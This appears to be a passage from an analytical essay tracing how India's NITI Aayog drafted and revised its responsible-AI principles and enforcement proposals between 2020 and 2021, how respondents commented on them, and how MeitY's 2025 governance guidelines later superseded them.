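The paper replaced "AI garage" with a reference to a test bed, which made the phrase worse from its critics' point of view. Mohandas and colleagues had feared that developers would test unproven systems on Indians, and "test bed" describes that more openly than "garage", which suggests building. They had also wanted India to lead globally by setting norms. The paper mentions global leadership, but through scaling up India's AI products abroad.

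NITI Aayog did not explain why it turned down particular requests, but it argued against early legislation. It said that regulation has historically failed to keep pace with technology, and that people do not yet understand the risks of AI well enough to design lasting rules. It wrote that countries generally reserve binding law for matters they understand well, and recommended that India match the strictness of its rules to the risk of each use. It also conceded more than it had in the draft, saying that simply applying existing laws to AI decisions might not be appropriate and that some aspects might need new legal protections.

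This is a reasonable argument against detailed technical rules, which can go out of date quickly. It works less well against SFLC.in's requests, which included clarity about citizens' rights and remedies. A right to challenge a decision and have a person review it would not depend on the kind of model used. NITI Aayog partly answered SFLC.in's question about how the principles would fit with data protection by pointing out that the Personal Data Protection Bill would let the new regulator issue codes of practice on AI and privacy. However, Parliament had not yet passed the bill.

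In the dispute over a moratorium, Mohandas and colleagues had treated the same uncertainty as a reason to hold off deployment. NITI Aayog also stressed how little anyone knew about the risks, but it concluded that the law should wait and proposed no pause in deployment in the meantime. The paper does use the word "moratorium" in a sentence about companies that had suspended facial recognition because of bias. NITI Aayog cited them to show that irresponsible AI is bad for business.

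### Fraud detection in public health insurance

The most detailed Indian example in the paper shows how an agency can limit the harm from an AI system's mistakes without a new law. The public health insurance scheme Pradhan Mantri Jan Arogya Yojana gives patients cashless treatment at approved hospitals, which it pays directly. The National Health Authority, which runs the scheme, uses AI to look for fraud among the many claims that arrive each day.

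When the system flags a case, it sends the reasons to the relevant state's anti-fraud unit, which investigates. The hospital is paid only after the unit has resolved every query about the case, so a false alarm delays payment, but the patient's treatment goes ahead regardless. People make the final decision, much as Mohandas and colleagues had wanted for systems that the government uses on citizens.

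The authority also wrote this concern into its contract with the supplier. It reserved 8 per cent of the bid evaluation for how well a system could learn from feedback to reduce false positives (honest claims flagged as fraud) and handle errors. Part of the supplier's pay depends on the ratio of correctly identified frauds to "the total amount of cases", which presumably means all flagged cases, because a ratio to all claims would not penalise false alarms. If the system flagged 200 claims and 120 were fraudulent, the ratio would be 60 per cent.

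If that were the only incentive, a supplier could score 100 per cent by flagging just the ten most blatant frauds and leaving hundreds of others undetected. The contract therefore also sets a minimum for the number of frauds the system must find and for their total value. Together, the two terms discourage the supplier from flagging too many claims or too few.

NITI Aayog described the design but gave no results, such as how often the system flags honest claims or how long hospitals wait for payment. Those figures matter to patients too, because a small hospital with many delayed payments might become reluctant to admit people on the scheme. 8 per cent is a modest share of the evaluation, so a bidder could do poorly on errors and still win on other criteria.

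### Whether the comments caused the changes

In the foreword, NITI Aayog's vice chairman, Rajiv Kumar, wrote that the paper incorporates feedback from consultations between ministries, large global consultations, one-to-one meetings with AI ethics experts, and "wider public consultations" over the previous 15 months. The paper does not link any passage to a specific public comment. In explaining how it chose the considerations, NITI Aayog listed expert consultations and workshops, a desk review of AI deployments around the world, and interviews with agencies deploying AI in India, but not the public comments.

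The main evidence left is matching wording, which is informative only if the wording is distinctive and NITI Aayog had no earlier source for it. The best candidate is the underlying principle. Mohandas and colleagues had written that AI systems must be "designed in a manner to enable fundamental rights", and the final wording differs in little more than grammar. The general idea was not new, since the World Economic Forum had described the principles as based on fundamental rights, and NITI Aayog's review of foreign rules noted that the European Union's ethics guidelines were too. But neither is a source for the phrase itself. It probably came from the submission, though a lawyer working on the paper could have written it independently.

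The case for "relevant stakeholders" is nearly as good. Mohandas and colleagues had contrasted the "primary user" with "impacted stakeholders". NITI Aayog's enforcement draft, issued three months after their submission, lists the training needs of a "User" and an "Impacted Stakeholder" separately. It also cites a report on healthcare by their organisation, the Centre for Internet and Society. The citation shows that NITI Aayog's staff used the group's research, but not that they used its comments.

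The commitment to affordable redress probably did not come from the public respondents. In its August 2020 article, the World Economic Forum listed "accessible and affordable grievance redressal mechanisms" among the measures under consideration. The same phrase appears in the enforcement draft, in the duties of ethics committees. If the July file contained those slides, as the slide numbers in the submission suggest, NITI Aayog had the phrase before the public commented. Mohandas and colleagues had asked for redress without digital tools but did not mention cost.

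Other changes have simpler explanations. A paper needs a definition of its subject more than slides do, and NITI Aayog took its definition from its 2018 strategy. One of the four beneficial projects belongs to the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which is testing a smartphone tool to identify underweight babies. Another comes from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, where researchers want to predict which expectant mothers will drop out of health programmes. The acknowledgements list experts from both institutions, as well as the National Health Authority, which is the most likely source of the insurance example.

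NITI Aayog added gig workers to the paper, although none of the known submissions on the July draft mentioned them. This is a useful check on the whole method, because it shows that at least some changes did not come from those submissions. NASSCOM may have raised the subject in its unpublished feedback, or a ministry or one of the experts may have suggested it.

In the acknowledgements, NITI Aayog names the World Economic Forum as "Knowledge partner" and thanks Microsoft for enabling legal input. Other contributors include Google, the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, John Havens and a colleague from IEEE, Gary Marchant, and academics such as Amit Sethi and Balaraman Ravindran. Within government, NITI Aayog thanks the IT ministry, the science and biotechnology departments, the Principal Scientific Adviser's office, the Reserve Bank of India and the health authority.

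The paper's acknowledgements do not name the Centre for Internet and Society, SFLC.in or the Centre for Communication Governance, the three civil society and academic respondents whose submissions are known. This is only weak evidence that NITI Aayog ignored them, because the list also omits the Observer Research Foundation, which took part in the expert consultation, and two of the three speakers whom SFLC.in named from the December workshop. But the respondent whose phrase most closely matches the paper's underlying principle received no public credit for it.

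## Enforcement: the second draft, the August 2021 paper and what followed

By the time NITI Aayog published the principles paper in February 2021, it had already held a second consultation, on how to enforce the principles. It released the enforcement draft on 17 or 18 November 2020. (Most respondents give the 18th, but The Tribune's report, *Niti Aayog proposes setting up oversight body for AI*, is datelined 17 November.) The first deadline for comments was 15 December. SFLC.in objected in *Our Comments on “Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIForAll”* that this was again less than 30 days, and that NITI Aayog had again issued slides instead of a full document. NITI Aayog later moved the deadline to 15 January 2021, giving respondents about eight weeks, twice as long as for the July draft.

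### The Council for Ethics and Technology

In July, NITI Aayog had wanted a research institution to look after the principles. In the enforcement draft, NITI Aayog proposed a new national body, the Council for Ethics and Technology, with seven roles:

1. Keep the principles up to date
2. Research the technical, legal, policy and social issues that AI raises
3. Clarify what counts as responsible behaviour, through standards and guidelines
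4. Widen access to tools and techniques for responsible AI
5. Educate officials, companies, universities and the public
6. Coordinate the sector regulators and find gaps between their policies
7. Represent India and other emerging economies in international discussions

None of these roles includes the power to investigate a company, fine it or hear a complaint. NITI Aayog reasoned that existing regulators were best placed to enforce rules and that the Council should advise them. An insurer's pricing system, for instance, would stay under the insurance regulator, and the Council would help that regulator identify risks and choose benchmarks. NITI Aayog cited Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Singapore's advisory council on AI and data as examples. The Council's members would come from computing, law, the relevant sectors, civil society, the humanities and social sciences,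 industry and standards bodies.

NITI Aayog's main argument for a new body was that several regulators were already making rules on data and AI, and that these could conflict when a system crosses sectors. It also argued that no single set of rules would suit every use, because risk depends on context. Facial recognition, for example, can be used to unlock the user's own phone or to surveil a crowd.

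### Ethics committees for public purchases

The draft is most concrete about public procurement. NITI Aayog suggested that a public body buying an AI system could set up an ethics committee and hold it accountable for keeping the system within the principles, from purchase to daily operation. Under the model terms, the committee would weigh the system's potential harm against its benefits, recommend whether to approve it, and decide how much review it needed, including any external audit. The committee would make sure people had an affordable way to complain about the system's decisions and the organisation protected whistleblowers who reported unethical practices. It would also keep a record of every review, including the risks it found, the plan for reducing them and the members' comments.

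NITI Aayog wanted at least seven members without conflicts of interest: a chairperson, a secretary from the organisation itself, a data scientist, a sector expert, a lawyer, a social scientist or ethicist, and a representative of the "stakeholder community". Most would check a specific part of the system. The sector expert, for example, would evaluate its safety and the complaints process. This filled a gap in the July draft's self-assessment guide, which assigned nobody to check the answers.

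But the committee could only recommend approval or rejection, so a department in a hurry could overrule it. NITI Aayog also described the community member as a representative of the "user community". Mohandas and colleagues had pointed out the same confusion of users with affected people three months earlier. In policing, where the users are the police, this wording could have deprived the people under surveillance of their only seat on the committee.

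### Rules for companies

NITI Aayog proposed voluntary self-regulation as a starting point for most private firms, arguing that India lagged in private investment in AI and that nobody yet fully understood the risks in Indian conditions. It added that public awareness and market forces had led companies in many other countries to regulate themselves. But market pressure works best when the person harmed is also the customer, and a job applicant rejected by a screening tool did not choose the tool and cannot switch to another.

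NITI Aayog made an exception for high-risk uses, which it defined as those that could cause significant harm to individuals. It said that following guidelines and standards might become mandatory for these uses. The Council would identify them together with sector regulators, and companies would show compliance through a self-declaration or an independent audit, depending on the level of risk.

The definition leaves out harm to society as a whole, such as propaganda that sets communities against each other, although NITI Aayog had listed malicious use as one of its two societal considerations. NITI Aayog evidently considered the definition unfinished, since it asked respondents to suggest a framework for identifying high-risk applications.

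NITI Aayog acknowledged that compliance costs might keep start-ups out of the market. It suggested inexpensive measures, such as making an existing manager responsible for ethics and using free courses and open tools. For research institutions, it proposed adding AI expertise to existing review boards and making government funding conditional on responsible practices.

### The arguments over a new body and binding rules

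In November, NASSCOM asked its members whether India needed such a body yet and how effective it could be. On 9 December, it arranged a meeting where NITI Aayog staff presented the draft to senior industry leaders and AI experts, and on 15 December it submitted its feedback. NASSCOM's summary of that feedback doesn't object to the Council and suggests that it also develop a market for qualified auditors. The suggestion was practical, because requiring independent audits achieves little if hardly anyone can carry them out.

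NASSCOM also suggested that India consider the five-level risk model of Germany's Data Ethics Commission. Under that model, systems at the lowest level would face no special rules, and those at the highest would be fully or partially banned. This is surprisingly strict for an industry body to suggest, though NASSCOM may not have wanted India to copy every level.

BSA (2021), a trade group for global software companies whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Amazon Web Services, supported the Council provided it remained advisory. It thought the phrase "enforcement mechanisms" in the title suggested a regulator and asked NITI Aayog to remove it. BSA argued that prescriptive rules could be counterproductive in an industry as young as AI, and that the right way to audit a system depends heavily on its context. It wanted procurement guidelines limited to a narrow set of high-risk uses, no preference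 for Indian products, and international standards instead of national ones.

BSA's argument about standards has some merit, since a small Indian exporter would struggle to meet a different standard in each market. But an international fairness standard may not include a test for caste bias, one of the harms NITI Aayog most wanted to prevent.

SFLC.in doubted that the Council could enforce anything. It said the mechanism would operate in a "regulatory vacuum", because India had no law on AI, and it repeated its complaint about missing remedies. It also criticised NITI Aayog for not separating the Council's work from that of the Reserve Bank of India, the securities regulator and the proposed Data Protection Authority. This overlap is less serious because the Council would only advise and could not issue orders that contradict a regulator's. A company could still follow the Council's guidance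 and then find that its regulator wanted something else. A statute could have dealt with both problems by giving the Council a legal basis and dividing the work between it and the regulators.

The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group in Delhi, called for robust regulation of the private sector and for restrictions on certain uses of AI, based on risk assessments. Its *Going beyond hashtags* says the group also raised the need for concrete overarching principles and the extent of the Council's role.

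BSA, NASSCOM and the Internet Freedom Foundation all accepted that the treatment of an AI system should depend on how dangerous it is, but they differed over how the law should handle the most dangerous systems. BSA's case for flexibility is reasonable for technical methods, which change quickly. It is weaker as an argument against any binding duty, because a law can require a lender to explain why it refused a loan without dictating how it builds its model.

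### The operations paper

NITI Aayog published the final version, the operations paper, in August 2021. *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021) kept the Council as an adviser, added experts on the environment, national security and cybersecurity, and extended its remit to the whole digital sector. The Council would be independent, help ministries draft legislation, and develop guidelines for committees in the states, some of which already had AI policies. The government in general would now do much of the work on research, tools and international dialogue, with the Council supporting it.

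Satish and Syal wrote that the Council must not become "just another layer of unnecessary supervision", and that sector regulators should continue to oversee AI in their own fields. This partly answered SFLC.in's question about overlap. But they did not propose a budget, give a date or name a ministry to set up the Council.

They also recommended regulating AI in proportion to its risk. If a system could violate fundamental rights or is highly likely to cause harm, the government should consider closer scrutiny and mandatory responsible practices. If the risk is low, self-regulation may be enough, supported by ways to complain and hold companies accountable. If the risk is unclear, regulators can watch the system in a sandbox, a controlled trial under relaxed rules. The reference to fundamental rights makes this test broader than the draft's "significant harm to individuals", since a system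 could violate many people's rights while harming each only slightly.

It is less clear how binding the rules for high-risk uses would be. In his introduction, NITI Aayog's chief executive, Amitabh Kant, wrote that the recommendations include "mandating" responsible practices in high-risk AI, but the chapter on companies says only that the government "may" mandate them.

Satish and Syal replaced the detailed terms for ethics committees with a statement that an expert body "may be formulated" for some projects, depending on the use. They wrote that it may include specialists in computing, law, social science and the relevant field, but did not mention whistleblowers, conflicts of interest, written reviews or a representative of the community. They warned that adding "more regulatory layers" to public procurement would be counterproductive, and said that review should guide a purchase without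 delaying it.

Neither appendix restores the terms. One describes toolkits from other organisations, including a Tamil Nadu scorecard for government AI systems and a World Economic Forum guide to choosing members of a company's AI ethics board. The other describes how foreign governments regulate AI by risk. A diagram of the Council's work gives that body, which did not yet exist, the task of writing model tender documents and operating procedures for the expert committees. This suggests that NITI Aayog had postponed the matter and left the safeguards to the Council.

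The table compares the main changes with the positions that respondents had taken.

| Subject | Enforcement draft | Operations paper | Whose position the change favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | "Enforcement Mechanisms" | "Operationalizing Principles" | BSA, though the word "enforcement" remains in the text |
| Regulation by risk | A "flexible risk-based approach" | Stricter rules as the potential for harm rises | NASSCOM most directly; BSA and the Internet Freedom Foundation also wanted treatment to vary with risk |
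| High-risk uses | Possible mandate where individuals could suffer significant harm | Possible mandate where a system could violate fundamental rights or is highly likely to cause harm | Internet Freedom Foundation, in part |
| Audits | Self-declaration or independent audit for high-risk uses | External audit as one option for companies | BSA, which wanted flexibility; nothing on NASSCOM's market for auditors |
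| Government purchases | Design standards that may become mandatory | Responsible practices mandatory for suppliers | Not BSA, which wanted guidelines for high-risk uses only |
| Standards | International ones when possible, local ones when required | Chosen mainly for Indian conditions; international ones when goals are shared | Not BSA |
| Ethics committees | Detailed model terms | An optional expert body | No known respondent asked for this |
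| Legal basis | None | Legislation "may be needed" later | Not SFLC.in |

The risk model is the change most likely to have come from a comment. Satish and Syal stated the principle in almost the same words that their appendix attributes to the German commission, whose model NASSCOM had recommended. The enforcement draft does not mention the commission. NASSCOM may therefore have brought the model to NITI Aayog's attention, but the German report was public and any of the expert advisers could have done so.

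The operations paper suggests that companies use internal ethics boards, self-assessment guides and external audits. The World Economic Forum had attributed the same three measures to experts in August 2020, so this passage probably came from them too.

### What became of the proposals

NITI Aayog next applied its principles to facial recognition in *Responsible AI for All* (2022), a discussion paper prepared with the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy and open for comment until 30 November 2022. Its case study was Digi Yatra, a government programme that lets air passengers check in and board by face scan. According to Kumar, in *NITI Aayog calls for policy and legal reforms*, the paper suggested an ethics committee for such systems, an idea that had been removed from the operations paper. A later version, *Responsible AI for All* (2023), carries a disclaimer that Vidhi is fully responsible for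 the findings.

Meanwhile, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) took the lead on regulation. According to the AI Now Institute, an American research group, NITI Aayog tries to set the agenda through principles and strategies, while MeitY handles policy and regulation.

In January 2025, MeitY published a government subcommittee's draft guidelines, which still drew on NITI Aayog's work. The Internet Governance Project (2025) reported that the subcommittee aimed to align its recommendations with the efforts of NITI Aayog, NASSCOM and the OECD. A summary by the law firm Fox Mandal lists both 2021 papers among India's existing frameworks. In its response, the Internet Freedom Foundation (2025) urged MeitY to keep India's approach "constitutionally anchored", as NITI Aayog had tried to do.

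MeitY then formed a new drafting committee, and the final guidelines of November 2025 differ considerably from the January draft. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) also contains seven principles, called "sutras". The committee adapted them from a report on AI in finance that a Reserve Bank of India committee had published three months earlier, not from NITI Aayog's principles. The first 47 references in the guidelines, which include those for the chapter on principles, cite neither 2021 paper. The only NITI Aayog document among them is a 2020 paper on data sharing.

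The drafters very likely knew the 2021 papers. LexisNexis' *India’s new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025) names Balaraman Ravindran as head of the committee, and NITI Aayog had thanked him in both papers. The Press Information Bureau (2025) lists a non-resident fellow of NITI Aayog among the committee's members.

Several of the old principles have close equivalents in the new list. Fairness and equity largely matches the old equality and non-discrimination, and safety and accountability both remain. Privacy no longer has its own principle, although India had a data protection statute by 2025. "Positive human values" is also gone, and its nearest successor is "People First", under which systems should have human oversight and reflect the values of the people they serve.

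The sutra "Innovation over Restraint" is the sharpest break from NITI Aayog's principles, which had not ranked innovation and caution against each other. It puts responsible innovation ahead of caution, other things being equal. Mohandas and colleagues had urged the reverse in 2020.

In a smaller change, MeitY asks under "Understandable by Design" for explanations that "the intended user and regulators" can understand. This leaves out the people affected by a decision, whose inclusion in NITI Aayog's principles paper was one of the gains of 2021.

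The guidelines go further on complaints than the 2021 papers, recommending mandatory grievance mechanisms in multiple languages and formats, and a national database of harm caused by AI. But they rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures, and conclude that India does not need a separate AI law at this stage. NASSCOM called that conclusion a "near-verbatim reflection of our position", according to Lokmat Times' *India’s AI guidelines favour coordination over control*.

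The Council for Ethics and Technology seems never to have been set up. There is no known announcement of its creation, list of its members or publication in its name. In 2025, MeitY's committee recommended a new AI Governance Group to coordinate ministries and regulators, study emerging risks and identify gaps in the law. NITI Aayog had intended the Council to do all of this work. The committee recommended the group partly because India had no lead regulator for emerging technologies. An expert committee would advise the group, and an AI Safety Institute would provide technical support.

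NITI Aayog had wanted the Council to be an independent forum where civil society and industry sat alongside technical experts. MeitY's committee proposed that the group be a small decision-making body of government agencies, which should find it easier to get ministries to act but gives outsiders less say. Under the plan, NITI Aayog would be one of several advisory bodies.

The government has not formally withdrawn the 2021 papers. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate (2026), a research group, wrote in February 2026 that the guidelines supersede NITI Aayog's earlier policy efforts. No official document states this. In an explainer issued the same month, the government's Press Information Bureau presented the seven sutras as the key principles of India's AI governance framework.
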